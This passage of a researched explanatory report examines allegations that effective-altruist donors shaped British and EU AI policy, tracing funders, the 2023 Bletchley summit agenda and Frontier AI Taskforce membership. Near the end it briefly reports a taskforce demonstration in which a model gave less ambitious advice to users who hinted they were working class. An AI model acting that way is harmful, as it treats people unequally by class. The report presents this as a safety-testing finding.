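# Allegations that effective-altruist donors shaped British and EU AI policy

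## Who are the donors, and what are they accused of?

Since 2022 journalists, campaigners and some politicians have alleged that a few wealthy donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with roots in Oxford, steered British and EU AI policy towards the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. In Britain the allegation mostly concerns 2023, when the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to examine the most capable models and then hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the EU it first concerned lobbying over how the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, should treat the largest models, and later the staffing of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models.

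Some of the donors publish what they give, so parts of the story are easy to check. It is much harder to establish whether the money changed a decision, and much of the commentary conflates giving money with changing policy.

### The ideas

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The name came later. In October 2011, MacAskill complained to colleagues that the usual term, "do-gooder", "sucks", and more than a dozen of them began looking for a better one (Quillette, 2023). The early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal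 welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), and AI safety later became a major focus for part of the movement. EA has no leader, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it. The centre's head, Zachary Robinson, acknowledges in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but says that global health and development has received much more money for years.

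Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, though definitions differ on how heavily. Scribner gives a fairly mild version, describing longtermists as people who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, define it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present concerns. This stronger version relies on multiplying the number of possible future people by a small reduction in the chance of extinction. If the future could hold a trillion people, a policy that cuts that chance by one in a million has an expected gain of a million lives, far more than a hospital that saves ten thousand. Müller and Spielkamp object that the small probability is somebody's personal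 judgement, with no record of past cases behind it, and that the calculation leaves out human rights.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many in the movement think advanced AI poses one, because nobody yet has a reliable way to keep an AI system obedient to human instructions and values once it is much more capable than people. People can worry about this without being longtermists, though the critics' focus on calculations about future people tends to obscure that. Vitalik Buterin, one of the donors below, put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9% in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement. Someone who believes the risk is that high has reason to be alarmed for the eight billion people alive now, without counting trillions of future people.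 Buterin's estimate is still a guess, so it remains open to the objection that such probabilities are invented, but the objection that future people are allowed to outweigh present ones mostly does not apply.

British and EU officials also used different terms for the technology. In 2023, the British government used "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models. EU officials usually spoke of a "foundation model", meaning a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. Foundation models are the wider category because they can be years behind the frontier, so rules for the two categories would cover different companies. The finished AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

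### FTX

Much of the suspicion about the movement's money dates from November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been EA's standard bearer, according to Scribner, and had presented getting rich as a way to give more away. He pleaded not guilty, but a New York jury later convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers and others. eNCA reported that the movement had grown steadily until 2022 and that the collapse badly damaged it.

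After FTX collapsed, organisations that had taken its grants found that they might have been spending customers' deposits. Critics asked whether an ethics based on adding up consequences had made the fraud easier to excuse. The collapse also showed how far one man's fortune could set the direction of a small field that answered to nobody outside it. A year later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, linked the two events. The dismissal came about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, while the Brussels negotiations on foundation models were still open.

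By that week, commentators had begun to use the EA label loosely. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, wrote that OpenAI "was founded on the principles of EA". Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, had described the company as a counterweight to Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, without mentioning EA.

FTX's failure is not evidence that the other donors' money, such as that from Facebook shares, was dishonestly obtained. But after 2022, journalists saw grants from EA-linked donors as worth looking into.

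### The donors

Five donors recur in the allegations, and Bankman-Fried is the simplest case. Bankman-Fried made a fortune from FTX, gave much of the AI money through the FTX Future Fund, and publicly embraced the EA label. The fund lasted less than a year, so any effect it had on the events of 2023 would have to come from grants it paid before it closed.

Dustin Moskovitz matters far more. He co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and with his wife, Cari Tuna, he set up a foundation called Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff and gives through Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said that month that it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025); Stanford PACS's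 *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts their total above $5 billion. The grants have funded malaria vaccine trials and work on housing reform, lead poisoning, farm animals and, since 2015, AI safety. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million for AI safety research, from a 2023 overview. The total is surely higher now, but $336 million is less than a tenth of $4 billion, which fits Robinson's remark about where the money goes. A growing share of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from other people, over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025.

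Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accepts its tie to effective altruism. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, a post on the movement's online forum, answered "Nope" to whether the new name changed that relationship, and promised continued funding for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Moskovitz's own position is less clear from the official record. Open Philanthropy's short biography of him, *Dustin Moskovitz*, names him and Tuna as the main funders but does not mention the movement.

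Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and helped to build Skype. According to Kahn, an early investment in DeepMind first made him fear superhuman AI. Tallinn went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. Both come up repeatedly in the British and European allegations. He keeps most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. One main channel for his grants is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which he pledged at least $10 million for its 2025 round. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* lists $51 million in grants for 2024, against a commitment of $42 million. Neither the overview nor Kahn's profile mentions effective altruism, so anyone who calls Tallinn an EA donor is inferring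 it from what he funds.

Buterin co-created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, at 19. He features in the allegations because of one gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site run by an American conservative group, values at $665.8 million. His views fit the EA label poorly. In late 2023 he published a long essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. People who want to speed AI up praised it, as did people who want to slow it down. Buterin takes extinction seriously, putting the risk at 8 or 9%, but he told 80,000 Hours that he takes just as seriously the fear that AI will produce a totalitarian world government, and that giving all the power to one strong organisation is a naive answer. A commentator at the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained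 drew an outsider's but reasonable inference from the essay that Buterin has little affection for EA, because the movement relies on central authority.

Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first programme of research grants soon after its founding, and InfluenceWatch lists the Musk Foundation among the institute's funders. He also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's book on longtermism as "a close match for my philosophy". That endorsement doesn't show that he belongs to the effective altruism movement, and he has since started his own AI company.

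The label "EA-funded" covers a varied group of donors. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy are often mentioned together, as in Müller and Spielkamp's paper, but their money comes from different people. The Institute's comes overwhelmingly from Buterin. The clearest tie to effective altruism documented in InfluenceWatch's profile of the Institute is funding from Founders Pledge, a group the profile identifies with the movement. Not all of the donors' money goes to work on extinction, either. Tallinn also funded work on algorithmic bias, transparency and privacy, which critics of the donors usually want more of. Between 2018 and 2020 he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for this work to Faculty, a London AI company with several British government contracts.

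A critic could answer that the effective-altruist label doesn't matter, because these people share a belief in catastrophic risk and that belief reached the ministers. This is a better argument than the one about EA. But a critic who makes it drops the claim of a coordinated movement, and still has to explain why the belief needed donors to spread when scientists with no tie to those donors hold it too.

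### The allegations

Four different complaints travel under the one heading, and they need different evidence.

The broadest accusation is that governments worried about extinction because donors had paid for the researchers, fellowships and campaigns that urged them to. Müller and Spielkamp describe a "general encroachment of effective altruist ideas, personnel, and money" into politics and philanthropy, and credit Politico and the European AI & Society Fund with tracking it. Orlowski, writing for a British readership, asked how "such a mad, apocalyptic ideology" had gained so much influence. Some of the movement's sympathisers agree that it has been influential. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in October 2026, told the reporter for eNCA's story that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. Brandes thinks this influence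 was a good thing, but neither he nor the critics offer much proof of it.

Other accusers target individuals, saying that people who advised governments had grants, jobs or shares that gave them a stake in their own advice. Journalists raised this complaint about the British Taskforce in 2023. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) makes a complaint of this kind without referring to effective altruism. Clifford, who had co-led the Bletchley summit, joined the American AI company Anthropic, and the article objects that British start-ups must now compete with a man who was supposed to champion them. No reply from Clifford was found.

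A third complaint, mainly from digital-rights campaigners, is that talk of catastrophe helped the AI companies. Müller and Spielkamp argue that if AI stays controllable, the warnings do the companies no harm, and if it doesn't, profits stop mattering. Meanwhile, a company can point to its safety research to avoid answering for harms its products do now. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies to oppose them. The donors' own stakes in AI companies strengthen this criticism, as does the next wave of giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and argues that independent scrutiny of the companies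 increasingly depends on their valuations. Officials in the Trump administration make the opposite accusation, that EA-linked groups load the industry with regulation. The two accusations could be true of different policies, but not of the same one.

The last complaint, which campaigners and some politicians usually add to one of the others, is that the donors are foreign and unaccountable. "Foreign" fits the donors better in Britain than in the EU, because Tallinn is a citizen of an EU member state. "Unaccountable" is accurate because no British or European voter can remove Moskovitz, but it also applies to private philanthropy in general, including the foundations whose money the European AI & Society Fund pools for its own grants. The complaint gains force only if the donors had some effect, so it depends on the answer to the first complaint.

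### Link, access, influence

Any of these stories can contain three separate findings, and it pays to keep them apart.

A person or group is "EA-linked" if they have a documented tie to the movement or to one of its donors. The tie can be a grant, a job, a membership, or the person's own description. These ties differ in strength, so the label means little unless the tie is specified. Grant databases and official registers usually show which kind of tie exists. For example, the Future of Life Institute's entry in the EU Transparency Register covers its activities and sources of funding.

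Access means that the linked person reached decision-makers through a meeting, an appointment or a place on an advisory body. Tallinn had access in Brussels years before the present allegations. He served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). The group had 52 members, so his membership alone shows little about what he achieved there.

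Donors influenced a decision if it would have come out differently without their contact with officials. Showing this requires evidence beyond the contact itself, such as drafts from before and after it, testimony from officials, and information about who else was pushing in the same direction.

An invented case shows how there can be a link and access without influence. A shipping heiress gives £2 million to an institute that campaigns for the licensing of large AI models. Between March and June the institute's director meets the technology minister four times, and in September the minister announces a licensing scheme. A newspaper can prove the link from the institute's website, which lists the grant, and the access from the minister's diary. The timing suggests influence. Then the ministry releases a draft from January, two months before the first meeting, that already contains the scheme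 with the same thresholds, which civil servants had adapted from the rules for medical laboratories. On this evidence, the heiress would have got the policy she wanted without paying for a campaign. If the January draft had set the threshold ten times higher and the June draft had adopted the institute's figure, there would be a case that the institute influenced the threshold, but not the decision to have a scheme.

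Published accusations often stop at the second step. Müller and Spielkamp point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They conclude that this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". The placement does show that a channel existed, but they name nothing that Heinrich did differently because of the fellow.

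Some kinds of influence are harder to show with this test than others. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" in 2015. If that is right, its largest effect on the ministers of 2023 may have been that they had a field of experts to consult, which no comparison of drafts would reveal. A missing third finding therefore leaves influence unproven but doesn't rule it out. A conflict of interest doesn't require the third finding. An adviser who holds shares in a company while advising on its regulation has a conflict even if all the advice was sound. The questions in that case are what the adviser held, whether the government knew, and what it did about it.

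## Did donor-funded groups set the agenda of the 2023 Bletchley summit?

In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risk from AI only once in a long policy paper on regulation. In November it hosted a two-day summit at Bletchley Park that included a session on humans losing control of advanced AI. Some journalists and campaigners have attributed the change at least partly to effective altruism and its donors. Groups funded by those donors did play a part. One organised the warning that officials paraphrased when they announced the summit, and others helped to spread the word "frontier". The evidence that they set the agenda is much weaker. Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit on this subject, and by mid-October the agenda had moved towards the concerns of the donors' critics.

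### From white paper to summit

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper (a statement of intended policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles, at first without new legislation. One box described a proposed central unit that would monitor risks falling between regulators, including "high impact but low probability" ones. The two examples given were existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) and AI's effect on biosecurity. The government wrote in the same box that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

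A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The government did not take up the idea. In April it committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce according to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a post by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, a group concerned with existential risk. Safety was only part of the taskforce's job at that point, and in June ministers still described it as a way to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

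In May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima. On 30 May more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A day later, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published in the New Statesman, still described the government as "keenly light touch". Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

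The agenda took shape in stages. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives, starting with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Its one example of a dangerous capability was giving people information that could undermine biosecurity. That month it also renamed the taskforce after frontier AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government then named two categories of risk as the focus, misuse (for example in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control. It wrote that other international processes and domestic policy were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. But the programme of 16 October, in the same series, included a roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime and inequality, alongside roundtables on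 misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control.

British law hardly changed in this period, and ministers' policy on legislation was much the same in November as it had been in March. In a speech on 26 October, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". A week after the summit Emran Mian, the senior civil servant in charge of digital technology, told MPs that the government saw no need for an AI bill. The change that needs explaining is therefore in what ministers talked about, spent money on and organised.

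### The accusation

In October 2023 The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, published a briefing on the taskforce. It attributed the choice of agenda to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy", citing as evidence a list of taskforce members' jobs, grants and investments. The press version, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), made the weaker claim that the taskforce "risks being unduly influenced by private interests". Both linked to a September Politico report, which Byline Times described as setting out concerns about the Alignment Research Center, an American group that tests AI models, and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, did not respond to Byline Times' questions.

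The advisory board's membership can't explain Sunak's decision to hold the summit, because the taskforce named the board in September, three months after the summit was announced. Its members could still have shaped the autumn agenda, and Mian later told MPs that the taskforce's early research had "animated" the roundtables. But their past employment doesn't prove that they did, and neither The Citizens nor Byline Times produced a draft agenda or an official's account to prove it.

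A week before the article on the taskforce, Byline Times published *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023), which also drew on The Citizens' enquiries but blamed technology companies. It said the summit "seems to have been hijacked by Big Tech players". Both charges could be true, but if the companies wanted this agenda and had influence with the Prime Minister, there is less left to explain by the donors' money.

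### Where the money went

Tiratelli (2023) had traced the donors' money two months before Sunak announced the summit, in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*, an article on the left-wing site Novara Media that covers research centres in three cities. Tiratelli is a sociologist and a fairly sympathetic critic who has given away a tenth of his income since 2014, in line with the movement's advice.

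- **Cambridge.** The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn helped to found, started in 2012 with funds from Musk and Moskovitz.
- **Oxford.** The Future of Humanity Institute had recently received $13 million from Moskovitz.
- **London.** The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that two former civil servants set up, had an income of over £2 million a year. Tiratelli attributes a substantial proportion of it to Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris.

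Tiratelli also counted £242,000 in donations from Moskovitz, Tallinn and others to a parliamentary group on future generations, an informal club of MPs and peers with no power over policy.

These figures come from press reports, not the donors' own grant records. Tiratelli does not split CLTR's income between Tallinn, Harris and other donors, so the article doesn't show how far the think tank depended on any one donor. Neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn appears to have responded to the article. CLTR's income was not far below the £2.7 million raised in 2021 by IPPR, a much better-known think tank that covers far more subjects.

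This money paid for researchers, and none of it went to ministers. The researchers wrote papers and answered government consultations, and some moved in and out of the civil service. The public evidence of this varies considerably in quality.

The best example comes from Cambridge. After the white paper came out, CSER reported that it cited two papers by current or former members of the centre. One was about malicious uses of AI, and the other argued that governments should monitor AI development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed an AI programme at the centre, was pleased that the government was considering monitoring the computing power used to train large models. He was also encouraged by the white paper's sentence on existential risk, and looked forward to "advising the Government" on putting the plans into practice. A centre that Tallinn co-founded had therefore contributed ideas, since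 it recommended monitoring and the government cited the recommendation, then considered a form of monitoring. It is less clear that the donors deserve the credit, because Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the one on malicious use. Nobody has shown who drafted the sentence on existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment reads as if he was glad to find it there, which is weak evidence that he didn't write it.

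CLTR had been in touch with officials in London before 2023. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the white paper, refers to a submission and "engagement" from the year before. This shows ordinary access, since anyone can answer a consultation.

The vaguest evidence is the movement of people between the research centres and government. A Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli that the centres had built a "revolving door" with the civil service. Tiratelli's examples are CLTR's founders and Impactful Government Careers, a mentoring service for officials. Its organiser was a civil servant taking a career break, which the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and experts in most fields move between Whitehall and outside bodies. The career break is striking because it means the movement's main support organisation was paying directly for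 networking inside the government, but Tiratelli does not connect it to any decision about AI.

### Other reasons for a summit

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave MPs the official explanation for holding it a week after it ended (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment had so far meant more capability, but not even the developers could predict which capabilities would appear. Sunak therefore wanted governments to meet in the "calm before the storm".

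Clifford had every reason to present the decision as a response to facts, but his account is plausible and doesn't depend on donor influence. However, when the white paper came out, ChatGPT had been public for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks, and ministers were still relaxed. The technology can't be the whole explanation for the change between the end of March and the beginning of June.

In those weeks, eminent people began to say in public that they were frightened. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March. Both signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, relayed reports that Sunak was increasingly worried and leaning towards revising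 the white paper's proposals. On 7 June, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* said that experts had warned the week before of a danger to humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons", which is nearly the same comparison the extinction statement made.

This is the strongest evidence for the allegation, because it shows more than access to government. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised the one-sentence statement, had received money from Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder. Eight days after the group published the statement, the British government was paraphrasing it to justify a summit.

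How much the statement influenced the summit depends on what would have happened without it. Hinton was already giving interviews, and the three company heads had already met Sunak. The statement put their worries into a form that a press officer could use, but Sunak would very likely have heard of them anyway. He also announced the summit on a visit to President Biden in Washington, which suggests that officials had been working on it before the statement appeared on 30 May. Clifford told MPs only that Sunak decided "in the summer", so the order of events is uncertain.

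The companies had better access than the research centres. They had the May meeting, and the June announcement quotes five business figures, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and nobody from a charity or a university. Some people in the industry suspected that this access had shaped the agenda. Hector Zenil, the founder of a healthcare start-up, told The Next Web (*Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues*, 2023) that he thought chief executives with money in frontier AI had influenced the summit's focus on it. Zenil offered no proof, but the way the summit defined frontier AI provides some evidence. In July four companies launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as ones that can handle "a wide variety of tasks" and exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. The government's introduction to the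 summit used the same phrase and described models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In November 28 countries and the EU endorsed almost the same definition.

Officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions from both "civil society and corporate actors", and the two are hard to separate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper from the same month as the industry body's launch, had contributors from OpenAI and Microsoft and also from CLTR and CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh had used the term "frontier models" in his comment on the white paper, and officials were writing of "frontier AI labs" by 7 June. The companies and the donor-funded centres shared a vocabulary and some of the same funders, and sometimes wrote together. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Byline Times, and Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind.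 Where the wording of the government's definition can be compared, it is closest to the companies' version, but it differs in an important way on existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, had complained in July that the term "frontier model" excluded existing models from regulation. The companies' definition does exclude them, but the government's phrase "match or exceed" covers the best models already on sale.

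Sunak also wanted a role for Britain. In the June announcement, the government presented Brexit as an advantage because it let Britain act faster than the EU. Five days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that Sunak planned to tell technology leaders he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation. That ambition helps to explain the summit's subject as well as its location. The EU was writing a law, and the G7 and the OECD had processes of their own. An EU official complained to reporters that AI was "a bit of a crowded space". PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* described frontier risks as the gap in knowledge that Britain could fill internationally, since the EU and the US had already started to shape regulation. A summit on the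 dangers of the most advanced models was new, whereas one on algorithmic bias would have added to existing efforts. London also had DeepMind, a £100 million taskforce and new offices for OpenAI and Anthropic.

This explanation best accounts for the choice of topic. The warnings issued in May, which donor money helped produce, may best account for the date.

### What the groups asked for and what they got

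If donor-funded groups had set the agenda, the results should look like their requests. Some do.

One of CLTR's three detailed recommendations was that a central unit for monitoring risks should follow good practice in risk management, but ministers had already proposed the unit in March. Another was that the government should try out a voluntary scheme under which the leading laboratories would share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. This partly happened. Over the summer, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the taskforce access to their models. On 2 November, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers backed testing by governments, which Clifford told MPs would take place before the companies released their next models. CLTR's submission and the first access agreements date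 from roughly the same weeks, and the companies had agreed to the idea themselves, so the match doesn't show that CLTR caused it.

CLTR's remaining request was the only one that would have bound developers: it called for technical standards that every developer of foundation models would have to meet, and for preparatory work on regulating frontier models. The government delivered neither in 2023. The Commons committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but ministers left it out of the King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws. Mian told the MPs that regulators had not shown they lacked powers.

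The Future of Life Institute got even less, since the pause it had asked for in March does not appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the participating countries signed on the first day. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They did not mention extinction or existential risk. They also called human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection "critically important", and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, the language of the March white paper. The Declaration is not binding, as Clifford confirmed to the committee.

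Participants discussed stricter measures at the summit but adopted none. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight "more ambitious" subjects that they left for later summits. One proposal was to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Another was that governments might sometimes treat a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. People who worry about extinction tend to favour such measures. The list also includes interference in elections and fair access to AI's benefits, so participants also deferred subjects that the critics cared about.

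The agenda moved towards what the critics wanted. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the original proposal had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that it widened over the summer as the government got feedback. Officials gave a similar account in their summary of consultations before the event, part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series, where they thanked civil society groups, businesses and academics for views that had "helped shape" the discussions. This is the closest thing to evidence in this episode that outside pressure changed the agenda, and the pressure came from people who thought it paid too much attention to catastrophe. Birtwhistle's account does support the accusers' claim that the first version was narrow, and no published draft shows who wrote it.

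Some supporters of work on existential risk felt ignored. The Convergence Analysis researcher read the plans in early October and thought it "a shame" that the summit would not address existential risk, apart from hints about losing control of AI. This criticism was a little unfair, because loss of control was one of the two official priorities and soon had its own session in the programme.

Accounts from the summit describe disagreement among those attending. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "doomer-ism" dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all". Meta had sent Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, to argue the optimists' case. Martin doubts the extinction scenario and worries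 that it diverts effort from nearer dangers, which makes his remark that it did not dominate every discussion somewhat more credible. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, delegates judged that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. Clifford told MPs that each roundtable had opened with a demonstration of the taskforce's work, and that one of these was about bias. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user's messages hinted that they were working class.

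### The open letter and the guest list

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, listed signatories including Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, along with trade union federations from Britain, Europe and the US. The signatories complained that the summit was a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that employers were already firing people by algorithm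 and police were using discredited software to predict crime.

In the passages that Cantwell-Corn quoted, the signatories blamed "a handful of big tech companies" and did not mention effective altruism or its donors. The letter is better evidence of how many organisations disliked the summit's agenda than of who set it, though people sometimes include it in accounts of EA donors' influence.

The signatories also complained about the guest list. When Byline Times asked for it in October, DSIT replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far in advance. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Clifford had already explained the small numbers on social media. He said that Bletchley Park was a small venue, that the organisers wanted a focused discussion, and that they were inviting only companies "building the most powerful models".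 He said the point was to scrutinise those companies, not to protect them from competition. About 150 people came in the end.

The final list of organisations, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series, has 46 names under academia and civil society. Six have a clear tie to the donors: Open Philanthropy itself, the Future of Life Institute, CLTR, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford body that grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute and has had Open Philanthropy grants. A looser definition would add a few more, since some of the universities and larger institutes on the list have also had grants. CSER does not appear. Six out of 46 is a lot for a small movement, but it is far from control. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software,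 and two signatories of the open letter, Mozilla (through its foundation) and the AI Now Institute. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry places went to American organisations.

No trade union is on the list, so the unions' complaint was correct. Many campaigners could have made the same complaint. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they had no invitation to Bletchley.

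Sunak does not seem to have answered the letter directly. The closest he came was a speech four days earlier, in which he said that extinction was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit had to deal with it. Mian gave a fuller answer on 8 November, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler told him that some organisations had felt left out. He said that the press had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical groups worried about extinction. He also pointed to the published list, which he thought favoured neither side, and he was right about that. He did not explain why there had been room for 40 companies and industry bodies but not for the TUC.

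## Did members of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce have conflicts of interest?

At least one did, according to the government. Ian Hogarth, the chair, owned shares in four AI companies that fell within the taskforce's remit, and he agreed not to profit from any rise in their value after his appointment. But the investigation that made the taskforce controversial was mostly about other people. In October 2023 The Citizens described the jobs, grants and investments of Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio, and Byline Times published a revised version. Public records, where they exist, support most of the facts, but the conclusions are less well supported. Byline Times presented money for a university laboratory as one man's income, and Clifford's and Bengio's alleged ties are mainly to Google and DeepMind, not to effective altruism.

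### Who held which post

The Citizens described all four as members of the taskforce, but some had much more power than others. Hogarth led it. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, had £100 million in funding for the taskforce, and could "make decisions at pace". The permanent secretary, DSIT's most senior civil servant, remained accountable for the spending.

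Christiano, Bengio and Clifford sat on the taskforce's advisory board, with Clifford as vice chair. The taskforce's first progress report, published on 7 September, named the board's seven initial members (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The other four were the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, was not on the board but was helping the taskforce plan its research in the weeks before the summit. The progress report does not mention any power for him or the board to approve spending.

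The Citizens wrote that the group included "several adherents" of effective altruism. It named two, Christiano and Krueger, but only Christiano sat on the seven-member board.

### What British rules count as a conflict

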